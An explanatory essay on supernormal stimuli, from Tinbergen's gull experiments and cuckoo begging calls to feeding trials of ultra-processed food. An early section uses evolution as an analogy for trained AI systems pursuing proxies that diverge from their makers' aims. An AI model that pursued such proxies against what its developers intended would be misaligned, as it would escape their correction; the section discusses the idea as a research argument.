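# Supernormal stimuli and the commercial exploitation of evolved human drives

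## What are supernormal stimuli, and why do they matter to arguments about AI?

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural one the response evolved for. In the standard example, from the 1930s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who coined the term, offered plaster eggs to birds whose own eggs are small and pale blue with grey speckles. The birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummies with black polka dots, as the psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli*. Barrett extends the idea to people, with sugary drinks, French fries and pornography among her examples. Writers on AI safety see supernormal stimuli as evidence that a creature shaped for one outcome can end up pursuing something else.

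Gulls make the same mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, made about two hundred dummy eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls paid little attention to colour or dots and ignored flat eggs, but would do almost anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. A biology textbook from Macmillan describes a goose that responds more strongly to a soccer ball than to a normal egg.

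Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, held that innate behaviour is a reaction to a few features of a situation and never to the whole of it. He called these features sign stimuli. A rounded shape is a sign stimulus for a gull on its nest.

The bird's urge to sit on eggs is a drive, an evolved motivation like hunger, sexual desire or the wish for approval. Roundness and size are proxies, things that an animal pursues, or a person measures, in place of what matters because the two used to go together. A live chick is what matters here, and in the nests of the bird's ancestors a big round object was nearly always an egg with a chick in it. An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. Natural selection is an optimizer because over many generations it keeps the variants that leave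 more descendants. Baerends also ran a search, on a much smaller scale, when he tested dummy eggs to see which ones the gulls would retrieve.

### Why selection builds drives

Natural selection favors traits that increase inclusive fitness, the biologists' term for how far an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. No known animal wants exactly this, for good reasons, although it might seem the simplest goal for selection to produce.

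One is timing. An animal receives its genes at conception, and whether they spread becomes clear only over the following generations, too late for the animal to learn anything from it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) go further in *The Past Explains the Present*, arguing that present conditions do nothing to explain how an organism is built. On their account, selection built it in the past, without foresight, and it behaves well today only so far as today resembles that past. They also warn that selection works by feedback, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, and that everyday language encourages people to think evolution has a goal and organisms share it.

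The other reason is that an animal couldn't do the calculation. To act on a wish for inclusive fitness, it would have to estimate how each meal or fight would change the number of its grandchildren and its cousins' grandchildren. Hunger is much easier to build. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how selection at first installed behaviours directly, such as growing toward light. In animals with larger brains, it installed drives like hunger and lust and left the animal to work out how to satisfy them. For example, people inherit hunger, but no gene codes for opening a refrigerator and eating a slice of cheese.

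The taste for sweetness shows how an evolved drive can go wrong. For most of human history sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them ate better and left more children, until the liking was universal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explains the mechanism in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's learning machinery. When it detects sugar, it makes the eater want more of the same kind of food. The circuit doesn't respond to whether the eater needs calories in the long run, or whether the food contains the vitamins and minerals that once came with leaves and nuts. It works as it did fifty thousand years ago, so it still makes people want more sugar now that chocolate is cheap.

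Yudkowsky took the essay's title phrase from Tooby and Cosmides. Organisms execute adaptations, meaning that they run the machinery past selection left them rather than compute what would maximize their fitness. Yudkowsky and Grognor note in *Adaptation Executors* that if taste buds tracked fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they don't. Gary Beauchamp, who then directed a research centre on taste and smell, similarly remarks in *A biological urge to pick carrot cake over carrots* (2011) that children and adults hear endless advice to cut down on sugar, salt and fat but show no inclination to follow it.

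In Yudkowsky's account, eating chocolate leads to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children, but he offers no data for the final steps. His argument doesn't depend on those steps. It depends only on the point that a liking for sweetness no longer guides people to the food that is best for them, and that nothing in the liking itself corrects for this.

### The evolution analogy

In AI safety this history serves as an argument by analogy. It has four steps:

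1. Natural selection shaped humans for one thing, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans came to pursue proxies of it, such as sugar, sex and fun.
3. In the modern world those proxies no longer lead reliably to fitness.
4. Training also shapes an AI system for one thing, so the system may likewise come to pursue proxies that fail when conditions change.

The last step depends on how developers make these systems. A training algorithm gradually adjusts an AI model's internal numbers to raise its score on some measure. The developers do not write the model's aims by hand, so they find out what kind of system they have only after training it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist draws on evolution because it is the only known case of an optimizer producing a general intelligence. He says that parental love once tracked the spread of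 genes quite closely, but does so less now that parents have many other ways to help their children. He argues that the link would break altogether if people could move their minds onto computers, because parents do not love their children for their DNA.

He adds some failures from animal breeding, where the optimizer is a person with a plan. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens, which did well by making their neighbours lay less. The optimist accepts all this but draws a milder lesson. She says a careful observer of early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex and sugar rather than gene frequencies. She thinks the hens surprised only breeders who had not thought through what they were selecting for.

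### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala objects to the first step. He argues that selection never aimed at fitness, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Selection acts on the traits themselves, which keep changing.

His worked example is a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene sets a moth's colour and comes in a light and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the original 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light version's fitness is therefore 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The share of light copies rises from 60% to 67.5%.

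The breeder was optimizing for pale moths, and it would be odd to call that optimizing for fitness. The two fitness figures measure how much the breeder's choice favoured one version of the gene. The arithmetic is the same if hungry birds do the choosing, as they did in England. Pale peppered moths were more common there until factory soot darkened the cities and gave dark moths better camouflage. When the air cleared, the pale ones came back. Fitness was going up during both changes, even though the moths were changing in opposite directions.

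Work outside the AI debate supports this reading. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under all of them. On this account, biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar point about cows. Nobody insists that a dairy farmer is "really" breeding them for fitness and not for milk. By the same standard, the optimist argues, selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease.

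Described that way, people look much less like a failure. They still want most of the things that selection favoured wanting, and Sotala points out that most of them still want children. Only 22% of respondents in one 2022 survey neither had children nor wanted them. He also rejects the claim that contraception cut a link that had held until then, since foraging peoples have long limited their families by other means, including infanticide. One reply to him is that a man who cared about spreading his genes could father hundreds of children through sperm banks with almost no effort or expense, yet hardly any man tries. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks for selection to act on, so men's neglect of them is not evidence of a broken aim.

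Sotala is right about the mechanism, and the first step of the analogy is imprecise as usually stated, but much of the argument still holds after the correction. Selection favoured certain drives because they led to survival and children in the conditions of the time. The drives persist, and in new conditions they can lead to other outcomes. Sotala accepts this weaker version. He rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows a trained system will, by default, diverge disastrously from what its makers wanted.

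### Two ways to call humans misaligned

Part of the dispute comes from using two standards without saying which. In AI safety, a system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what it should, and for humans "should" has at least two meanings. The standard can be inclusive fitness, or it can be what people themselves value after thinking about it with the facts in front of them. Philosophers call this informed approval of one's own desires or choices "reflective endorsement".

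Contraception is a failure only by the first yardstick, reproductive fitness. A couple who want two children, have two and then use contraception leave fewer copies of their genes than they could have, but they have the family they wanted. Compulsive gambling can be a failure by both yardsticks. A gambler who loses the family's savings while wishing throughout to stop is acting against their own considered values, and if the losses also end their marriage or leave them without the means to raise children, their fitness suffers too. A trait can also promote fitness but conflict with what people value. Selection probably favoured sexual jealousy, for example, and plenty of people would be glad to have less of it.

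Definitions often combine harm to reproduction with harm to a person's other goals. *Superstimuli*, by brook, Multicore and Ruby on the AI Alignment Forum, defines superstimuli (another name for supernormal stimuli) as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral world but harm "survival, reproduction, or other high-level goals". A condom might qualify under "reproduction" and a slot machine under "other high-level goals", but these are very different complaints. Yudkowsky's essay separates them. How chocolate affects the spread of someone's genes is a question for biology, whereas what eating it means is a matter for the eater's own moral philosophy. Yudkowsky himself thinks it tastes good, wishes it did less harm, and would be content to see either the chocolate or his biochemistry redesigned.

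The second yardstick is the relevant one for commercial products. The serious objection to a snack or a video feed is that people consume it in ways they would not choose on reflection, not that it lowers the frequency of their genes. Supporting that objection requires evidence about what people endorse, which an evolutionary explanation cannot provide.

### Novelty and exploitation

A proxy can stop matching its target in more than one way. In a novelty failure, conditions change and create a mismatch that nobody was searching for. In an exploitation failure, an optimizer searches for inputs that trigger the proxy and benefits from them.

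A hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car is a novelty failure, because rolling up works against foxes and no carmaker set out to defeat it. The usual natural example of exploitation is the cuckoo. Its chick hatches in the nest of another species, such as the reed warbler, and begs with a call that sounds like a whole brood of the host's young, so the parents bring more food. Natural selection acted as a search for calls that benefited cuckoos, and the result of such a search may work only on the victims it was tuned to. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment with barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Cuckoo calls did not make the swallows feed their young more often, and the males fed them less.

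The human cases are harder to sort. Barrett mostly attributes them to novelty, since human instincts formed on the savannah and the world then changed faster than evolution could follow. She also notes that animals encounter supernormal stimuli mainly when experimenters build them, while humans build their own, and people who build things for sale have reason to prefer designs that sell. Yudkowsky includes both novelty and commercial motive when he describes the taste bud's modern environment as one of "cheap chocolate and constant bombardment by advertisements".

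Evolved drives may go wrong mainly because the modern world is new, or mainly because companies and other optimizers search for their weak points. The lesson for AI depends on which cause matters more. If it is novelty, the main worry is that an AI system will meet conditions its training never covered. If it is exploitation, developers also have to plan for users and other AI systems that search for inputs that make the system fail.

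## What did the animal experiments show?

A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. The parent responds by bringing up food. Chicks peck before they have had much chance to learn what a parent looks like, so a researcher can show them a painted model and count the pecks. In the 1930s the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested chicks with two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red patch painted yellow. According to Tinbergen, the first two chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

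### The red rod

Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck took the method much further in *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick* (1950). They showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, to find out which features mattered. Models with a long, narrow bill drew unusually strong responses. The chicks responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. It hardly resembled a gull, but they pecked at it faster than at a realistic head.

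Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the angle of view explained this. A chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks longer and thinner than from the side. They attributed the effect of the white rings to contrast.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested that explanation on an island colony in the Bristol Channel and found little support for it. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot also respond supernormally, so the bias is probably older than the spot. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the bias comes from feeding instead. When offered a choice of food, chicks picked items that were red, thin or white-striped, like the rod. But the experiments could not rule out a third possibility, that the bias is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired.

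Other experiments on gull chicks had mixed results. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill*, chicks pecked more when the spot was larger. But in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman tested an extremely long, thin bill because of Tinbergen and Perdeck's result, and it had no advantage over the standard model. A shape that is supernormal for one species may not be supernormal for related species.

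### The experiment Tinbergen never ran

In an earlier part of the gull work, Tinbergen painted patches of different colours on yellow-billed models. His original data, published in 1948, showed that chicks pecked most at the black patch, though textbooks often cite the work as proof that they prefer red.

He later blamed his design. He had presented the red-patched model more often than the others, and he suspected that the chicks had lost interest in it. He adjusted the figures to allow for this, and in later accounts he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often. He told Dutch readers in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* (Tinbergen, 1955) that model tests had shown that newly hatched chicks peck at every red object within reach. He cited an April 1948 article, apparently the same one that had reported the black result. He also passed on a letter from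 a ten-year-old girl in Cheshire, who had watched a young gull walk up and peck hard at a red scab on her little sister's knee.

The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate compared the sheets with the published versions and began to discuss the differences in lectures. Some students then suggested repeating the experiment.

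*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes two versions of the experiment, both using replicas of the original models. The first followed the original design, in which red appeared more often than the other models, and red again failed to come first. In the second, all the models appeared equally often, and red moved to the top while the order of the others stayed the same. Interest in the red model had fallen disproportionately in the first version, as Tinbergen had guessed.

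So his corrected figures were roughly right, although he should not have presented them as the result of an experiment he hadn't done. The preference for red now rests on better evidence than he had. The reruns did not test the rod, but they showed that repetition can weaken the response to a favourite stimulus enough for another to rank first. This matters for any comparison with products that people encounter every day.

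### Eggs, fish and insects

Large eggs are the most familiar supernormal stimuli. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers as birds that respond more strongly to certain egg sizes or colours than to normal eggs. Tinbergen's songbirds preferred blue dummy eggs so big that the birds kept sliding off them.

A single object can also trigger two drives at once. Herring gulls mostly ignore an egg's colour, but they throw red objects out of the nest. When Tinbergen offered a gull a normally shaped egg painted bright red, it repeatedly began to sit down and then broke off to peck at the egg. If it managed to sit, it responded to the feel of the egg instead of its colour.

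Male three-spined sticklebacks, Tinbergen's best-known fish, court females whose bellies are swollen with eggs. Tinbergen found that males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more intensely than a dead female with a flat one. This is good evidence that the swollen belly outweighs all the other details of shape, but it doesn't show that the dummy was a supernormal stimulus. To show that, males would have to court the dummy more intensely than a live female full of eggs.

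Experiments and observations on insects give clearer examples. Male silver-washed fritillary butterflies respond to the flashing of a female's wings, and respond more strongly when an experimenter speeds up the flashing. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and covered in small glass bumps. The bottles weren't designed to attract beetles, so the mistake arose only because they were new to the beetles' environment.

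### Why exaggeration works

Selection can shape responses only to things that animals encounter. A gull that sat on pebbles would have left fewer chicks, so selection worked against responding to objects that were too small. But gulls never encountered eggs the size of a football, so selection could not act against a preference for them. Any such preference could persist unnoticed until someone made the egg. Ross-Smith describes simple neural network models in which hidden preferences of this kind arise as a by-product of learning to recognize ordinary signals.

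Learning within a single lifetime can produce a similar bias, which psychologists call peak shift. When an animal is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, it then responds most to a third, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. In a 1959 experiment, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at slightly longer wavelengths. The pigeons then pecked most at around 540 nanometres.

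The usual explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, is that reward builds up a tendency to respond and lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back. Both spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's behaviour reflects the difference between them. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking a 10-centimetre disc and nothing for pecking an 8-centimetre one. Let excitation be a bell curve of height 1 centred at 10, and inhibition a bell curve of height 0.6 centred at 8, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 2. The net response to a disc of size x is then

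e^(−(x−10)²/8) − 0.6 × e^(−(x−8)²/8)

| Disc size (cm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks near 10.7, a size the bird has never seen. As size increases from 10, excitation at first falls slowly, because its curve is flat at the top, while inhibition falls faster, so the response rises. At larger sizes little inhibition remains, and the response declines as excitation continues to fall.

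This model therefore predicts a modest exaggeration and can't by itself explain why a bird would prefer a giant egg. *A Century of Generalization* (2003), Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist's review of how animals extend a response from familiar stimuli to new ones, offers part of the explanation. It separates qualities such as the wavelength of light, where responses usually peak and then fall, from intensities such as loudness, where responses often keep rising well past anything in the animal's experience. Ghirlanda and Enquist also found much the same patterns in inherited and learned behaviour, and argued that supernormality and peak shift are essentially one phenomenon. Ross-Smith instead sees them as two ends of a range, differing in how much depends on experience.

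### Exploiters in nature

If receivers have hidden preferences, other organisms can evolve to exploit them. A single cuckoo chick can't show its foster parents as much open mouth as a whole brood can, so it compensates with a begging call that sounds like a brood. Bee orchids of the genus *Ophrys* exploit the mating drive of male insects. Their flowers imitate the scent and look of a female, and a male that tries to mate with one flower carries its pollen to the next.

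Some animals also have hidden mating preferences for traits that males of their own species lack. Male túngara frogs add an extra note to the end of their mating call. Males of a related species, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, never make that note, yet Ross-Smith cites experiments in which females of that species preferred calls that included it. Female least auklets, a small seabird, prefer males wearing an artificial crest, although their own males have none. In such a species, females would already prefer the first male to develop the ornament. This preference need not harm the females. Red ornaments, for example, often depend on pigments that animals can get only from food, and a sick or badly fed male can't display them well.

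Cuckoos harm their hosts, so there ought to be some limit on how far they can exaggerate their signals. In *Parasites and Supernormal Manipulation*, Øistein Holen and colleagues (2001) used game theory to work out that limit. In their model, the parasite chooses how strongly to signal, and the host either accepts every signaller or rejects those above some intensity. A stronger signal brings the parasite more care but also makes it easier to tell from the host's own young.

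As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 nests in 100 hold a cuckoo, and 10 of the hosts' own 95 broods beg as intensely as the cuckoos do. Hosts that abandon every nest with such begging lose 10 of their own broods for every 5 cuckoos they avoid. If abandoning their own brood is as harmful as raising a cuckoo, they do better to accept every nest. If the cuckoos beg so intensely that only 2 of the hosts' own broods match them, hosts that reject such nests do better and will become more common. But if only 1 nest in 100 held a cuckoo, accepting every nest would be better even with only 2 matching broods.

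Holen and colleagues conclude that supernormal manipulation is stable only where parasites are rare enough, and that parasites can exaggerate less as they become more common. That limit depends on hosts evolving, which takes many generations, so it doesn't protect people from a recently redesigned product.

### From gulls to people

Barrett argues that supernormal stimuli govern human behaviour as powerfully as that of other animals. Her 2010 book extends the idea beyond food and sex to nurturing, romance, territory and defence, and it treats television as an exaggerated source of laughter, smiling faces and sudden action. Much of her argument is by analogy, pairing a drive with a modern product that seems to exaggerate what the drive responds to. Tinbergen and Perdeck, by contrast, counted pecks at the rod and at the head.

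Direct comparisons in people are harder to find. Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted portraits with photographs and found that the painted eyes and lips were larger and rounder. Ross-Smith cites this as evidence of supernormal preferences in humans. But the study shows what artists paint, and a closer parallel to the gull experiments would measure how viewers respond.

The philosophers Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing raised broader objections in *Amusing Ourselves to Death?* (2010). They point out that Tinbergen's idea of a supernormal stimulus was part of a larger theory, in which an inborn mechanism recognizes a sign stimulus and triggers a fixed sequence of behaviour. Researchers who study animal behaviour have since abandoned most of that theory, but evolutionary psychologists still use the concept as if it were intact.

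This objection undermines Tinbergen's explanation more than his observations. Gulls still retrieve big eggs, and accounts based on generalization can explain why without a releasing mechanism. But the change of theory weakens any suggestion that people are helpless to resist the right trigger, because generalization depends partly on experience, and an adult choosing a snack has decades of it. Tinbergen's 1948 review describes Alfred Seitz's finding that a male cichlid fish reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males that had grown up among other fish never courted any model, however accurate. Ross-Smith's gull chicks also began by pecking at a wide range of things and quickly adjusted with experience.

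De Block and Du Laing also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture. Unlike gulls, people make supernormal stimuli for one another, warn their young about them, and acquire tastes that no inborn preference predicts, such as a liking for chilli or black coffee. Culture can therefore strengthen a supernormal stimulus or help people resist it, so an inexperienced chick's response is a poor guide to how a society will react.

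Their last doubt concerns overeating, the example most writers give first. People might eat too much because food has become cheap and always available, even if no single food draws a stronger response than its natural counterpart. Overeating caused by abundance alone would be a novelty failure and would not require a supernormal stimulus. Separating the two explanations requires feeding trials that let people eat as much as they want of either diet and vary only the kind of food.

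## Is processed food designed to be overeaten, and does the design work?

In the best-known trial of ultra-processed food, people ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. Both diets offered plenty of food, so abundance alone can't explain the excess. Participants did not rate the ultra-processed food as more pleasant. Later trials suggest that calorie density and texture matter more than taste, because they let people take in more calories before they feel full.

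Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. They form the top category of NOVA, a system that sorts foods by how and why manufacturers process them. Louie (2026) points out in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* that the category includes not only sweets and fizzy drinks but also some wholegrain breads and fortified plant milks.

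### How manufacturers tune a food

One method is to search for the best-liked recipe. Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist who consulted for food companies, varied a product's ingredients in small steps, asked ordinary consumers to rate each version, and fitted curves to the ratings. Liking usually rises with sugar concentration up to a peak, which the industry calls the bliss point, and then falls. According to the journalist Michael Moss's book *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), Moskowitz prepared 61 formulas for a new cherry-vanilla Dr Pepper and ran nearly 4,000 tastings in four American cities.

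As a made-up example, suppose a drink's average rating on a 100-point scale is 70 − 2(s − 10)², where s is the percentage of sugar. The rating peaks at 70 when the drink is 10% sugar. It is still 68 at 9%, but only 38 at 6%. Because the curve is nearly flat at the top, a company can use a tenth less sugar with almost no drop in the rating. It also learns how far it can cut sugar to save money before it starts losing customers.

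People dislike drinks that are too sweet, which limits how far a company can exaggerate a drink's sweetness. Breast milk is about 7% sugar and most sodas are 10 to 12%, according to *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026). Companies can go further with solid food. Candy corn can be 81% sugar, while a banana is under a quarter carbohydrate.

People don't always eat the most of the food they like best. As they eat a food, their liking for it drops faster than their liking for other foods, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. This explains why someone who wants no more stew may still want cake. Moskowitz observed the effect while working for the US Army, where soldiers soon tired of strongly flavoured rations such as turkey tetrazzini but could go on eating white bread. Moss reports that manufacturers learned to prefer complex flavours with no single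 dominant note. They also sell similar foods in different flavours. Barbecue crisps and sour cream crisps contain nearly the same fat and starch, but switching flavours revives some of the appetite.

Flavour companies also work on the timing of flavour. Gearhardt and colleagues quote two flavour designers from Givaudan, one of the largest flavour companies, who told the television programme *60 Minutes* that they wanted a burst of taste at the start and a finish that fades, so that people eat more. One of them replied "That's a good word" when the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste.

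Texture affects how fast people eat. Manufacturers mill grain finely, strip out fibre and sometimes add enzymes that break down starch, which makes puffed snacks melt in the mouth. Soft food needs less chewing, so a person can swallow many calories before feeling full.

Removing water from food packs more calories into each gram. A 200-gram stew with 200 calories has an energy density of 1 calorie per gram, and removing 100 grams of water doubles it. Kevin Hall ran the main feeding trials at the US National Institutes of Health. In IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview in a food technology magazine, he explains that manufacturers dry food to lengthen its shelf life and stop bacteria from growing. So some features that promote overeating began for other reasons. If these features also raise sales, a company that keeps its best-selling recipes will keep the features too,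 whether or not anyone there knows why the recipes sell.

### Thresholds for hyperpalatable food

In 2019 the psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues proposed a numerical definition of hyperpalatable food. They analysed foods that earlier researchers had described as hyperpalatable and drew thresholds from their contents. A food qualifies if it meets any of these three:

| Pair | Threshold |
|---|---|
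| Fat and salt | More than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat, and more than 20% from sugar |
| Carbohydrate and salt | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20% sodium by weight |

About 62% of the foods in a US government database qualified. Home-cooked food can qualify too. A cheese omelette with 200 calories, 15 grams of fat and 0.4 grams of sodium per 100 grams gets 68% of its calories from fat and is 0.4% sodium by weight, which puts it well over the first threshold. A food can qualify whether or not people like it, which is why Hall calls the term something of a misnomer.

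Fazzino and colleagues later applied the thresholds to brands that tobacco companies had owned. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. From 1988 to 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29% more likely than competitors' foods to meet the fat-and-salt threshold, and 80% more likely to meet the carbohydrate-and-salt threshold. By 2018 the difference had disappeared, and hyperpalatable foods were common regardless of a brand's past ownership. Competitors may have copied the recipes. The tobacco companies may also have bought brands that already sold more hyperpalatable foods, and the comparison can't show what those brands would have sold under other owners.

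### The comparison with cigarettes

Gearhardt and colleagues include the ownership history in a larger argument that companies design and sell ultra-processed foods in much the same way as cigarettes. They compare the two under five headings.

| Heading | Cigarettes | Ultra-processed food | Support for the claim about food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Nicotine held at 1–2% of weight | Refined carbohydrate and fat balanced to please without cloying | Nutrient contents, with intent argued by analogy |
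| Speed of delivery | Additives such as ammonia that speed nicotine to the brain | Broken-down fibre and starch that people eat and digest quickly | Research on processing and digestion, with intent argued by analogy |
| Hedonic engineering | Menthol, sugar and cocoa | Fading flavours, bright colours, a tuned crunch | Flavour designers' own words and the trade press |
| Ubiquity | Lighters, vending machines, smoking almost everywhere | Microwaves, vending machines, delivery apps | A Coca-Cola executive's remark and the history of retailing |
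| Deceptive reformulation | Filters and "light" brands | "Low fat" and "sugar free" labels | Labels and marketing, with deception argued by analogy |

The evidence for the two columns is uneven. The cigarette column relies on Brandt's book *The Cigarette Century*, which draws on internal papers that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. For the food column, Gearhardt and colleagues mostly quote public statements by people in the industry. The "food industry documents" that they say make the intent explicit are a trade advertisement and a newsletter.

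Company papers support a narrower link. In the Milbank Quarterly webinar *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026), Gearhardt said that tobacco companies brought what they knew about profiting from cigarettes into the food supply. Gearhardt cited Kim Nguyen and colleagues, who had used tobacco industry archives to show that the companies applied their expertise in flavours, colours and marketing to children's drinks. This is good evidence about those drinks, but much weaker evidence about frozen pizza or about companies that no tobacco firm ever owned.

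Replying to critics in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) argue that the comparison doesn't require identical products because it is about how companies in both industries optimized products for repeated use while stressing personal responsibility and scientific doubt. They disclose that the work received funding from Vital Strategies, a public health organization, and that Gearhardt has advised law firms on ultra-processed food. The case for deliberate design doesn't depend on whether such foods are addictive. Showing that the design works requires an experiment, because intent alone doesn't prove it.

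### Do people eat more of it?

Several writers had suggested that companies engineer ultra-processed food to have "supernormal appetitive properties", but before 2019 no randomized trial had tested whether people eat more of it. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which ten men and ten women lived on a research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The kitchen served about twice the calories each person needed, and the researchers told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals served on the two diets had nearly the same calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre.

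People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the other. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. One hypothesis is that people eat until they have had enough protein, so they ate more of the ultra-processed menu because it contained slightly less protein. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most about half of the excess.

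Ratings of the meals' pleasantness differed by 4.8 points out of 100, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Ratings of hunger, fullness and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. But people ate the ultra-processed meals about 17 calories a minute faster.

The UPDATE trial in England tested healthier versions of both diets for longer. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, recruited 55 hospital staff who were overweight or obese and already got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered all the participants' food to their homes for eight weeks on each diet, and both diets followed the British government's nutritional advice. People lost weight on both diets, but less on the ultra-processed one (1.05% of body weight) than on the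 minimally processed one (2.06%). A largely ultra-processed diet therefore doesn't always cause weight gain.

### Taste or fullness?

The ultra-processed foods in Hall's first trial were low in fibre, so the kitchen dissolved fibre supplements in drinks. With the drinks included, the ultra-processed and unprocessed menus had the same energy density. But drinks do little to fill people up, and without them the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram, compared with 1.06 for the unprocessed meals.

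A second trial separated the possible causes. People ate each of four diets for a week, all matched for fat, carbohydrate, protein, fibre, sugar and salt. The meals had these average contents, with energy density measured without drinks:

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Energy density (calories per gram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
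| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyperpalatable | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, light, less hyperpalatable | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |

Hall's *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* gives interim results from 18 of the planned 36 people. The largest difference in intake between diets was about 1,000 calories a day, and the others were about 200, 630 and 170. The slides do not label the comparisons, but the three smaller differences add up to the largest. This suggests that people ate about 1,000 calories a day more on the second diet than on the first, that cutting hyperpalatable food removed about 200 of those calories, and that cutting energy density removed another 630. The remaining 170 could be due to chance. People again rated the meals as about equally pleasant.

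The trial has since finished, and Hall says the full results support the same conclusion. People overate on the dense, hyperpalatable diet, and lowering both properties prevented overeating, even though about 80% of the calories still came from ultra-processed food. The evidence on hyperpalatable food is weaker than the evidence on density. Even the "low" diets got more than half their calories from hyperpalatable food, so the trial tested a moderate reduction, and no diet combined low density with a high share of hyperpalatable food.

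Eating speed did not differ between the four diets, but a Dutch trial, Restructure, shows that it can affect how much people eat when energy density stays the same. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each, both about 95% ultra-processed. One consisted of foods whose texture slows people down and the other of foods they eat quickly. The researchers told participants that the study was about types of protein, so that their expectations would not affect the results.

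People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet than on the fast one, and 37 of the 41 ate less on it. They liked the two diets equally, rating both about 70 out of 100, and felt about as full after meals on either. The fast diet contained more fat, 33% of its calories against 22%, but the gap was still about 310 calories after a statistical correction for fat.

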